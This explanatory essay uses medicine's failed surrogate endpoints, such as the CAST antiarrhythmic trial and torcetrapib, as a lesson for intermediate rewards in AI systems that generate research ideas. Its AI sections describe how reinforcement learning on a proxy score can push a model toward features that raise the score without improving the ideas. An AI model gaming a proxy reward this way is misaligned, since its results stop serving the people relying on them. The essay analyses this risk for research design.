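# Surrogate endpoints in medicine as a lesson for intermediate research rewards

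## What are surrogate endpoints, and what is an intermediate research reward?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that medical researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as stroke. Researchers can show within weeks that a drug lowers blood pressure, but showing that it prevents strokes takes years. They accept the quick measurement because they expect a drug's effect on it to predict the drug's effect on the outcome. That expectation has held in some cases and failed badly in others, most famously with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks but raised the death rate.

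People who build AI systems to propose research ideas face a similar choice. They want findings that hold up and work in use, but establishing one can take years, whereas a small experiment gives them a number the same afternoon. If they use that number to train or steer the system, it becomes an intermediate reward. Medicine has decades of experience with such substitutes.

### The vocabulary of trials

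In a randomised trial, researchers divide participants into groups by chance, give one group the treatment and another a placebo (a dummy pill) or an existing treatment, and compare what happens. Comparing the groups gives an estimate of the treatment effect, which is the average difference that the treatment causes. People with high blood pressure have more strokes, but they also differ from other people in age, diet and many other ways. *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* warns that such observations cannot settle whether lowering blood pressure would lower the risk. A randomised trial can settle this because its groups differ at the start only by chance.

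The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) gives the standard definitions of the other terms. It is a glossary from the Biomarker Working Group of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An endpoint is a precisely defined variable that researchers analyse statistically to answer the trial's question. A clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives, and is medicine's version of the final outcome, the thing people want for its own sake. A biomarker is a measured characteristic, such as a molecule in the blood, a shape on a scan or the pressure in an artery, that indicates a normal bodily process, a disease process or a response to treatment. By definition, it does not measure how a person feels, functions or survives.

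A biomarker becomes a surrogate endpoint when researchers use it in a trial in place of the clinical outcome. The glossary requires only that they *expect* it to predict benefit or harm, based on some scientific evidence, so a biomarker that later turns out to mislead was still a surrogate.

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes surrogate endpoints from intermediate clinical endpoints, which patients experience directly and researchers can observe before death or irreversible harm. One of its examples is exercise tolerance in heart failure. Unlike a drop in blood pressure, which may bring a patient no benefit, being able to walk further is a benefit even if the treatment turns out not to prolong life.

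### Why researchers accept a substitute

Strokes are rare during a trial, even among people at risk. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants, 4.0% of whom had a stroke over a median of 4.15 years. Lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 5 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg) cut the risk of stroke by 13%.

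Those figures are enough for a rough calculation of how big a trial has to be. Suppose that 4% of an untreated group will have a stroke and that the drug brings this down by 13%, to about 3.5%. The researchers must detect a gap of half a percentage point, in a population where nearly everyone in both groups returns the same answer, no stroke. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

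n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two stroke rates, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional 5% significance level. The answer is about 21,000 people per group, whom the researchers must then follow for four years.

For blood pressure, the formula becomes n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ², where σ is the spread of readings between people and δ is the difference to detect. With a spread of 20 mm Hg, as Adler and colleagues report for participants at the start, and a difference of 5 mm Hg, the trial needs about 250 people per group. The trial can be smaller because every participant supplies a usable reading. *Can measurements show if a treatment works?* (Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, 2020) makes the same point for lay readers.

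Real trials look much like this. In the BaxHTN trial of baxdrostat, a newer blood-pressure drug, researchers randomised 796 patients to two doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to the European Society of Cardiology. Cancer researchers have a similar incentive to use endpoints that give results sooner. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that, for one form of early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about 6 for 20% to either die or have the cancer return. A trial that counts recurrences as well as deaths could report in about half the time.

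Strong evidence supports blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint for stroke. Many trials of drugs that work in different ways have shown that lowering systolic pressure reduces strokes, and the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* cites these trials as the reason a change in blood pressure can substitute for a change in stroke risk.

### Predicting, judging and aiming

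Blood pressure does three jobs in medicine, and they need different evidence.

The oldest use is forecasting, in which a doctor estimates a patient's chance of a stroke from their blood pressure. This requires only that people with higher readings go on to have more strokes, for whatever reason.

*Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials*, a paper on trials of treatments for ageing, notes that a marker can predict a disease without being a surrogate for it. To judge from blood pressure whether a drug prevents strokes, a researcher needs the drug's effect on blood pressure to predict its effect on strokes.

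Breast cancer shows how large the gap can be. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and if the tissue removed in surgery contains no remaining tumour, oncologists call this a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues recount an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had a hazard ratio of 0.44, so at any given time they suffered relapse, death or a similar event at less than half the rate of the others. A complete response was therefore an excellent predictor of how a patient would do. But treatments that produced more complete responses did little more to prevent those events. The trial-level R² was 0.03, meaning that differences in the response rate accounted for about 3% of the variation in the treatments' effects on the later events. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 trials and the treatments varied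 a good deal, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.25, would indicate a weak surrogate.

A surrogate's third use is as a target. *Systolic blood pressure targets below 120 mm Hg* reports that European guidelines from 2024 suggest lowering systolic pressure to 120–129 mm Hg in patients who tolerate the treatment. A doctor following that advice raises doses or adds drugs until the reading falls into the range. This use needs more evidence than blood pressure having correctly indicated whether some drugs worked at their ordinary doses, because a target encourages people to use whatever moves the number and to go beyond the levels that earlier trials covered. The FDA cautions that some therapies that improved a validated surrogate in one setting have proved useless or harmful in another, usually through effects that the surrogate does not measure.

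When they have the resources, medical researchers test a treatment target directly by counting the outcomes it is meant to prevent. *New pharmacological agents and novel cardiovascular pharmacotherapy strategies in 2024* summarises the BPROAD trial, which assigned people with type 2 diabetes to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 or below 140 mm Hg and counted strokes, heart attacks and other major events over a median of 4.2 years. The lower target led to fewer major events, 1.65 per 100 person-years against 2.09, but more cases of symptomatic low blood pressure and of excess potassium in the blood. A doctor who checked only blood pressure would have seen that the target was met but missed the excess potassium.

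A reward in an AI system is always a target for optimization. Evidence that an early score predicts which ideas succeed, or even that it judges them fairly, therefore doesn't settle the important question of whether optimizing for that score produces more successful ideas.

### Idea generators and what a reward does to them

An idea generator is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, methods or experiments. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one from large language models and connected it to a system that tests its ideas. The generator writes an idea in ordinary language, and a second model, or another copy of the same one, turns it into changes to an existing program. A scheduler then finds free processors to run the experiment, which produces a score.

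That score is the reward. Each output gets one, and the training or search procedure is designed to increase it. In one of their two research problems, Si and colleagues asked for better ways to train a small language model. Each idea got 25 minutes of training time, and its reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, a measure of how badly the trained model predicts text held back from its training. Ideas whose code failed to run scored zero. The problem comes from a public contest that ranks methods by how long they take to reach a fixed loss. Si and colleagues used 1/loss instead so that all runs would last equally long, and they call it a proxy. It stands in for speed in the contest, which itself stands in for a training method that people would want to use on large models.

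A reward can act on a generator in two ways, and Si and colleagues tried both.

Evolutionary search leaves the model unchanged and varies the best ideas. For the training problem, the system produced 80 ideas per round. After the first round, half of the ideas were variations on earlier ones that had beaten the starting program, and this share grew from round to round. To get the variations, the system pasted the successful ideas into the model's instructions and asked it to combine their strengths. For the rest, it showed the model a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different.

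Reinforcement learning samples a large batch of ideas from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine what it writes) to make ideas like the high-scoring ones more likely and ideas like the low-scoring ones less likely. Then it repeats the process. When an evolutionary search ends, a researcher can throw away the list of ideas and still have the original model. After reinforcement learning, the weights themselves have changed to favor ideas like the high-scoring ones, including any features that raised the score without making the ideas better.

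Either method needs many scores. In the training problem, the reinforcement-learning run had 68 rounds of 128 ideas, or about 8,700 experiments. At 25 minutes a round, with the experiments running in parallel, the training time alone was a little over a day. The same run would take 68 years if the researchers had waited for the final outcome in each round, allowing just one year for other groups to repeat each result, try it on bigger models and start using it.

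Rare outcomes would also be a problem, as they are in stroke trials. Few research ideas end up mattering, so almost every reward would be zero and the system would have little to learn from. Whether an idea succeeds also depends on who takes it up and what else comes out that year.

So builders turn to early signals, which are results available soon after someone proposes an idea, such as those from a small training run, a benchmark, or a laboratory assay. An intermediate reward is a training or selection score computed from such a signal before anyone knows the final outcome. Si and colleagues warn that the best ideas at small scale may bring no gain at larger scale or on other data.

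### How the two cases line up

| | Medicine | AI-generated research |
|---|---|---|
| What people try out | A drug | An idea |
| What they can measure soon | A marker, such as blood pressure | An early signal, such as the loss after a short training run |
| What they want in the end | Survival | A lasting result |
| What the quick measurement decides | Drug approval | The reward |

The comparison in the bottom row is the weakest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* describes how regulators can approve a drug on a surrogate alone, but they decide on one drug at a time, and people read the file. A reward is used to decide thousands of cases without human review, and it shapes the ideas that come next.

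Some AI researchers have begun to borrow the medical reasoning. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) sets a strict condition for replacing one outcome with another in AI experiments: the change under study must have the same effect on both. The medical condition is weaker, because a fall in blood pressure only has to predict a fall in strokes, and the two cannot be equal when they are measured in different units. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the medical version to companies that score changes to their AI products offline before testing them on users. Such companies usually check whether the automatic scores agree with human judgement of individual outputs, but this does not show whether a change that raises the score also improves outcomes for users. To find out, Schultzberg treats each product change as the equivalent of a clinical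 trial. In a test on 183 changes from the archive of the website Upworthy, the effect on the score was only weakly related to the effect on user outcomes.

The comparison in the table needs to be tested, and early signals in research may turn out better or worse than medical markers have. Medicine is a useful place to start because its researchers often measured the marker and the outcome in the same trial. For example, *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) compares reductions in blood pressure with reductions in stroke across 18 trials.

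## What happened when drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks?

In the late 1980s, American researchers gave heart-attack survivors drugs that had already suppressed their irregular heartbeats. Over the next ten months, these patients died at more than twice the rate of similar patients who took a placebo. This study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), became medicine's standard example of a surrogate endpoint that failed.

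### Why doctors suppressed extra beats

The irregular beats were ventricular premature beats, extra contractions that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, before the next normal beat is due. Many people have them without noticing, but after a heart attack they are a bad sign. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, 8 to 15% of patients who recover from a heart attack die within a year. About half of those deaths are sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm breaks down. CDEK's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)* notes that in population studies, complex extra beats seemed to add to the risk of sudden death independently of how badly the heart was damaged.

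Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats already existed. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls that doctors expected these drugs to prevent sudden death, because patients with extra beats were at higher risk of it. Many doctors thought this so obvious that they considered a placebo-controlled trial unethical.

There was already some evidence against these drugs. Beta-blockers reduced deaths after a heart attack, but they have many effects besides steadying the heart's rhythm. No trial of any other rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes a 1983 systematic review that found no evidence that such drugs lowered death rates. Supporters could reasonably reply that most of these trials were small, that they had not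 selected patients with frequent extra beats, and that they might have used the wrong drugs or doses.

Meanwhile, two new drugs reached the US market, flecainide in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms, if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Their use soon spread beyond these conditions. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes a large marketing campaign whose advertisements played down the drugs' known ability to cause arrhythmias. It also reports that the drugs became very popular for suppressing benign extra beats. By the spring of 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

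Philosophers of medicine still disagree about what was to blame, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the two positions. Jeremy Howick presents the usual account, in which the case shows that statistical evidence should outrank reasoning from mechanisms. Bennett Holman answers that the drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case can't settle which kind of evidence is better.

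### The pilot study

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study in 1982 to find out whether a proper trial was feasible. The researchers enrolled 502 recent heart-attack patients with at least ten extra beats an hour or at least five short runs of them, and followed them for a year on one of four drugs or a placebo. They counted a drug as effective if it cut the extra beats by more than 70% and the runs by more than 90%.

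The drugs did well on that surrogate measure. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) gives success rates of 83% for flecainide, 70% for encainide, 66% for moricizine and 52% for imipramine, against 37% for the placebo. Patients on flecainide and encainide also had fewer adverse effects than those on the placebo. The study was too small to detect an effect on deaths.

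The placebo group's 37% deserved more attention than it got. The number of extra beats varies a great deal from day to day. In *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction*, Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991) calculated how often this variation could be mistaken for a drug effect. Among the 100 placebo patients, 27% appeared to have achieved a 70% reduction on their first recording after starting the placebo, and 48% had done so at least once after six recordings. Over the year, 19% died, developed heart failure or had a worsening arrhythmia. Without a placebo group, a doctor watching one patient could easily attribute such an improvement or harm to a drug that had not caused it.

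### A trial of patients who had already responded

CAST began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a plan to randomise 4,400 patients. Eligible patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour that caused few or no symptoms.

Before randomising anyone, the investigators ran an open-label phase averaging three weeks, in which doctors and patients both knew which drug the patient was taking. They tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine at up to two dose levels and used a Holter monitor, a portable recorder that the patient wears, to check whether the drug cut the extra beats by at least 80% or the runs by at least 90%. Patients who responded then entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to stay on the drug that had worked or switch to a matching placebo.

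By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had started the open-label phase. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989) on the trial, 1,727 of them (75%) had responded and been randomised. Of these, 1,455 were assigned to encainide, flecainide or placebo, and 272 to moricizine or placebo.

The drugs had therefore already suppressed irregular heartbeats in every patient the investigators compared. This largely ruled out two explanations often offered when a drug fails to prolong life: that it did not change the marker enough, or that it failed in the patients whose marker did not respond. Some of the apparent responses during the run-in phase must still have been due to chance, as in the pilot study, though the stricter 80% threshold made this less likely.

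The open-label run-in also removed many of the patients whom the drugs were most likely to hurt, which left a favourable group in which to test them. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues, 1991) examined 318 patients who survived the run-in but were not randomised, about 70% of them because the drugs had failed to suppress their extra beats or had caused adverse events. These patients were older and had weaker hearts than those randomised to placebo, and 8.5% of them died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of the placebo group.

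### The deaths

On 11 April 1989, the trial's independent safety board reviewed the interim data, and later that month the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide. In the preliminary report that August, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5.

The final analysis appeared in 1991 and included slightly more patients and more deaths than the earlier one. It covered 1,498 patients followed for a mean of 10 months. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

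| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Noncardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |
| Risk of death | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The death rate was 2.4 times as high among people who took the drugs as among those who didn't (8.3% versus 3.5%). The difference of 4.8 percentage points means about one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs for ten months. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and noncardiac deaths, which the drugs had no obvious reason to affect, were about equal in the two groups.

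Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Deaths from other cardiac causes were also more common on the drugs. After a new heart attack, eleven patients on the drugs and three on placebo died of shock because their hearts had become too weak to keep blood flowing to their organs.

### Why nobody had noticed

Doctors had been prescribing these drugs for two or three years, and the manufacturers' records covered more than 3,000 patients. Pratt and Moye (1990) point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that those records contained no sign of the danger, but a randomised trial revealed it with only about 725 patients on the drugs.

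One reason is that survivors in the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), repeat heart attacks and nonfatal rhythm disturbances. Even a doctor who saw patients regularly and asked the right questions would have found nothing unusual about those on the drugs before one of them died.

The death rate among patients taking the drugs did not look unusual. A risk of 8.3% in ten months is about 10% a year, within the 8 to 15% that doctors expected in the first year after a heart attack. But unusually few people died on placebo. Pratt and Moye note that the placebo group's rate of arrhythmic death was as low as that of heart-attack survivors with no ventricular arrhythmia in earlier trials. Wyse and colleagues attribute this at least partly to sicker patients having dropped out before randomisation. The drugs had therefore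 raised an unusually low risk of death to an ordinary one, which no one could have known without the placebo group.

The drugs would even have looked good in everyday practice. In a later analysis of data from CAST and its successor, investigators compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had 0.59 times the second group's risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest. Those patients were also healthier in some other ways, such as having less history of heart failure, but their risk was still 0.66 times the second group's after the investigators adjusted for such differences.

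Patients whose irregular heartbeats disappeared on treatment did better than those whose irregular heartbeats persisted, mostly because the patients who responded were already at lower risk. A doctor who saw this pattern in practice would naturally have concluded that the treatment had saved them. The complete responses in breast cancer patients, described earlier, can mislead in the same way, but those treatments merely failed to deliver the expected benefit, whereas encainide and flecainide were killing some of the patients who seemed to prove that the drugs worked.

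### Moricizine and the second trial

Moricizine had shown no significant excess of deaths by 1989, so the investigators continued testing it in a revised trial, CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they now sought patients at greater risk, who had more to gain. Patients had to enter within 90 days of their heart attack and have a left ventricle that pumped out no more than 40% of its blood with each beat. The investigators also allowed a higher dose.

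The investigators also changed the run-in phase. In CAST, everyone had taken an active drug during this phase, so deaths in it had no comparison group and did not count in the main result. In CAST-II, the investigators randomised 1,325 patients for the first 14 days as well. In those two weeks, 17 of the 665 patients who took moricizine (2.6%) died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who took a placebo or nothing (0.5%).

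The long-term results were much less alarming. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. The investigators stopped the trial in August 1991 because of the early deaths and because they calculated less than an 8% chance of finding a survival benefit if they continued.

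With the original design, the trial would have made only the second comparison, and moricizine would have looked useless but fairly harmless. A run-in phase allows a clean test of whether suppressing the irregular beats helps, but it hides any harm the drug does while doctors are finding out who responds. *New insights into the definition and meaning of proarrhythmia* (Wyse, Morganroth and colleagues, 1994) examined this starting period in 3,840 patients from CAST and its pilot. Arrhythmic deaths were three times as common on active drugs as on placebo (1.6% against 0.5%), but new episodes of sustained, nonfatal ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm) were equally rare in both groups, so a doctor watching only for nonfatal problems would again have missed the harm.

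### The search for a mechanism

The investigators wrote in 1991 that they did not know how encainide and flecainide had caused the extra deaths. Most later explanations involve ischaemia, a shortage of blood to part of the heart muscle.

A heartbeat is a wave of electrical activity that spreads through the muscle and dies out because the tissue behind it needs time to recover before it can fire again. Flecainide slows the wave by blocking the sodium channels that cells use to fire. This can be useful in healthy muscle, but in ischaemic muscle, where the wave already travels slowly and unevenly, the drug can block it along one path while it continues slowly along another. By the time the wave gets back, the tissue can fire again, so the wave keeps circling, which is known as re-entry. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, consider re-entry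 a plausible explanation for the deaths in CAST. More than a third of the trial's patients had received no treatment to reopen or bypass their blocked arteries, so many probably still had ischaemia.

Experiments on dogs support this. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* compares dogs during acute ischaemia with dogs whose heart damage had healed. Flecainide set off arrhythmias in the first group at around 0.75 micromoles per litre of blood plasma, which is within the normal range for patients on the drug. It took about 20 times that concentration in the second group. The arrhythmias during acute ischaemia also tended to be worse, and were usually ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping.

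Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, counted each trial patient's first event, whether angina, a nonfatal heart attack, or a cardiac death or arrest. The totals were almost identical, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, against 17 on placebo. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the drugs did not change the number of ischaemic episodes but made people more likely to die of them. If so, a Holter recording on an ordinary day could not have revealed the danger, which arose only when the blood supply failed. This would also explain why, as Pratt and Moye observed, the excess deaths were spread over the whole follow-up period instead of clustering at the start.

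Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues, in *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, found another clue in the type of heart attack. Some heart attacks leave a lasting mark on the electrocardiogram called a Q wave. Heart attacks without Q waves often leave living muscle with a poor blood supply. Among patients without Q waves, the drugs multiplied the risk of death or cardiac arrest by 8.7, compared with 1.7 among the rest. The larger figure is uncertain because only 1.0% of the placebo patients without Q waves died or had an arrest, almost certainly no more than two or three people.

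Ischaemia may not explain all the excess deaths. In *Time to arrhythmic, ischemic, and heart failure events*, Hallstrom, Anderson and colleagues (1995) also found that encainide and flecainide seemed to turn ischaemic events into deaths, but the excess deaths were just as likely to follow an episode of heart failure. They could not identify a specific mechanism. Flecainide also weakens the heart's contractions, which might explain some of the deaths from shock and heart failure. All of these analyses came after the result was known, and the investigators had not designed the trial to distinguish between these explanations.

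More recent patient records give some support to the ischaemia explanation. Karakasis and colleagues describe a cohort from Emory University in which drugs in flecainide's class were not associated with excess deaths overall. But among patients with obstructed coronary arteries, survival free of adverse events was markedly worse on these drugs than on sotalol, another rhythm drug. Doctors chose which drug each patient got, so the comparison is much weaker than a randomised one. Flecainide is still used for atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder of the heart's upper chambers, mostly in people without structural heart disease.

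### How many people died?

No one counted the deaths outside the trial, so the available figures are extrapolations. The journalist Thomas Moore claimed in *Deadly Medicine* that antiarrhythmic drugs had killed more than 50,000 people during the two years when CAST was enrolling patients. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate that, at the peak of their use, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, more than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War.

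By a rough calculation, encainide and flecainide would have killed nearly 10,000 people over ten months if all 200,000 people taking them in 1989 had faced the same extra risk of death as the trial's patients, 4.8 percentage points. But many were taking the drugs for other rhythm problems, and some had never had a heart attack. CAST did not estimate the risk to these people. An estimate of 50,000 deaths in two years requires assuming more users, a higher risk, or similar harm from other antiarrhythmic drugs.

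Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) tested Moore's claim against national statistics in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*. The age-adjusted death rate from coronary disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the two drugs were near their peak, and to 103 in 1990, after sales had dropped by 75%. They found no temporary rise in the death rate, and calculated that an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have been easy to see.

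That is good evidence against the largest estimates, provided that coronary deaths would otherwise have fallen in a straight line, but it is weaker evidence that the drugs did little harm. Anderson and colleagues also found that total sales of the wider class of antiarrhythmics did not grow when encainide and flecainide arrived, which suggests that doctors were mostly switching patients from older drugs. If the older drugs were also killing people, the switch would have changed the national death rate very little.

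## How often have surrogates misled, and which have held up?

CAST became famous because its result was so bad, so it is poor evidence of how often surrogate endpoints mislead. Surrogates are the main measure in between 17% and 78% of trials, depending on the disease and the definition, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. *Clinical drug trials in general practice* reports that the FDA approved nearly half of its new drugs from 2005 to 2013 on surrogate outcomes alone, as it did every diabetes drug it approved from 2003 to 2013. Some surrogates have failed badly in large trials, while doctors have used others successfully for decades.

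### Better readings and more deaths

People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, which doctors often call good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes the ILLUMINATE trial, in which 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib.

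After a year on torcetrapib, patients had 72.1% more HDL cholesterol than at the start. But they died at 1.58 times the rate of patients on atorvastatin alone (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19), and had heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate. NEJM Clinician reports that the investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years but stopped after a median of 550 days.

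Torcetrapib also cut low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, by 24.9%. Researchers trust LDL much more than HDL as a surrogate. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* lists LDL as a surrogate for heart attacks, alongside blood pressure for stroke. Both cholesterol readings therefore improved, but systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg, potassium fell, and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body hold on to salt, went up. Barter and colleagues took these changes as evidence of an off-target effect, meaning one that does not pass through the marker, but they could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

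Milrinone makes a failing heart contract more strongly. *A Comparison of Oral Milrinone, Digoxin, and Their Combination* (DiBianco, Shabetai and colleagues, 1989) reports a 12-week trial in which 230 patients with moderately severe heart failure took milrinone, the older drug digoxin, both or a placebo. Milrinone significantly increased the time patients could exercise on a treadmill. This is better evidence than a laboratory reading, because being able to exercise longer is itself a benefit.

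The PROMISE trial then tested whether such patients lived longer. Its report, *Effect of oral milrinone on mortality in severe chronic heart failure* (1991), covers 1,088 patients with severe heart failure who took milrinone or a placebo on top of their usual drugs for a median of 6.1 months. Mortality was 28% higher on milrinone, and 53% higher among patients with the worst symptoms, who might have seemed most in need of a stronger heartbeat. More patients on milrinone also went into hospital (44% against 39%). The investigators found no subgroup that lived longer on the drug. They still described its effects on blood flow as beneficial, and did not know how it caused the deaths.

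The ACCORD trial tested a treatment target rather than a single drug. The marker was glycated haemoglobin, the share of haemoglobin in the blood with sugar attached, which reflects a patient's blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Higher levels go with more heart attacks and strokes. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports on 10,251 patients with a median level of 8.1%, all of whom had cardiovascular disease or extra risk factors for it. Doctors aimed for a level below 6.0% in a randomly chosen half of the patients and for 7.0 to 7.9% in the rest.

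After a year the median level was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group, so the intensive treatment had lowered the marker. But 257 patients in the intensive group died, against 203 in the standard group. Each group had about 5,125 people, so roughly 5% died against 4%, or one extra death for every 95 people treated intensively. The investigators ended the intensive treatment after a mean of 3.5 years. Their main measure, which combined nonfatal heart attacks, nonfatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths, showed no significant difference (352 events in the intensive group against 371). The intensive group also had more episodes of low blood sugar that required someone else's help, and more patients who gained over 10 kilograms.

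The excess of deaths shrank after the intensive treatment stopped. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that longer follow-up showed no lasting effect on deaths from any cause. The rate of cardiovascular death in the intensive group was 1.49 times as high as in the comparison group during treatment, and still 1.20 times as high over the whole period.

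ACCORD resembles the training of an idea generator more closely than the other trials do, because doctors kept adjusting the treatment until the surrogate improved. Its result is also among the less certain. If intensive treatment had no effect on mortality, a difference as large as the one in ACCORD would occur by chance about one time in 25. The figure is about the same for milrinone in PROMISE. The evidence against torcetrapib is stronger, and the evidence against the heart-rhythm drugs in CAST is stronger still.

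### Denser bones that broke more often

Sodium fluoride harmed patients in a different way. People with denser bones have fewer fractures, and fluoride makes bone denser. In a four-year trial, 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who had already fractured at least one vertebra took calcium and either 75 milligrams of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo.

Compared with the placebo group, women on fluoride gained 35% in bone density in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, near the hip. Yet they had slightly more new spinal fractures (163 against 136, a difference that could be due to chance) and three times as many fractures elsewhere (72 against 24). Density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone with a thick, hard outer layer. The researchers concluded that fluoride added to the spongy inner bone at the expense of the outer layer and made the skeleton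 more fragile.

Only 135 of the women completed the trial, so its exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) pooled several trials and confirmed that fluoride increases bone density in the spine without preventing spinal fractures. It also found that higher doses cause more fractures elsewhere, so raising the dose to get a better scan would have done more harm.

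### Slower cancers and unchanged survival

Cancer researchers often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies. A drug that delays progression in enough patients can look good on this measure even if it kills some others, because worsening cancer is much more common than death in the early years of a trial.

Something like this happened in BELLINI, a trial in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The trial enrolled 291 patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. All were assigned two standard drugs, plus venetoclax for about two-thirds of them and a placebo for the rest. The ASCO Post's *Venetoclax Added to Bortezomib Plus Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma* summarises the first results, after a median follow-up of 18.7 months. Median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax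 and 11.5 months with placebo, and 19% of patients on venetoclax had a complete response, compared with 3% on placebo. But 21% of the venetoclax group had died, compared with 11% of the placebo group. Serious infections were equally common in the two groups, but eight patients on venetoclax died of an infection and none on placebo did.

The later data from BELLINI are less stark. *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) gives the final results after a median follow-up of 45.6 months. The gain in progression-free survival had lasted (23.4 months with venetoclax against 11.4 with placebo), but the gap in deaths had mostly closed, to 40% against 37% by the figures in AJMC (2025). The hazard ratio for death was 1.19, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.77, so it is uncertain whether venetoclax raised mortality over the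 whole period. The interval does make it very unlikely that the drug improved survival by anything close to the 42% reduction in the rate of progression or death. Kumar and colleagues advise against using venetoclax in myeloma patients generally, though there were hints in the first results that patients with a particular genetic change in their cancer might do better on it.

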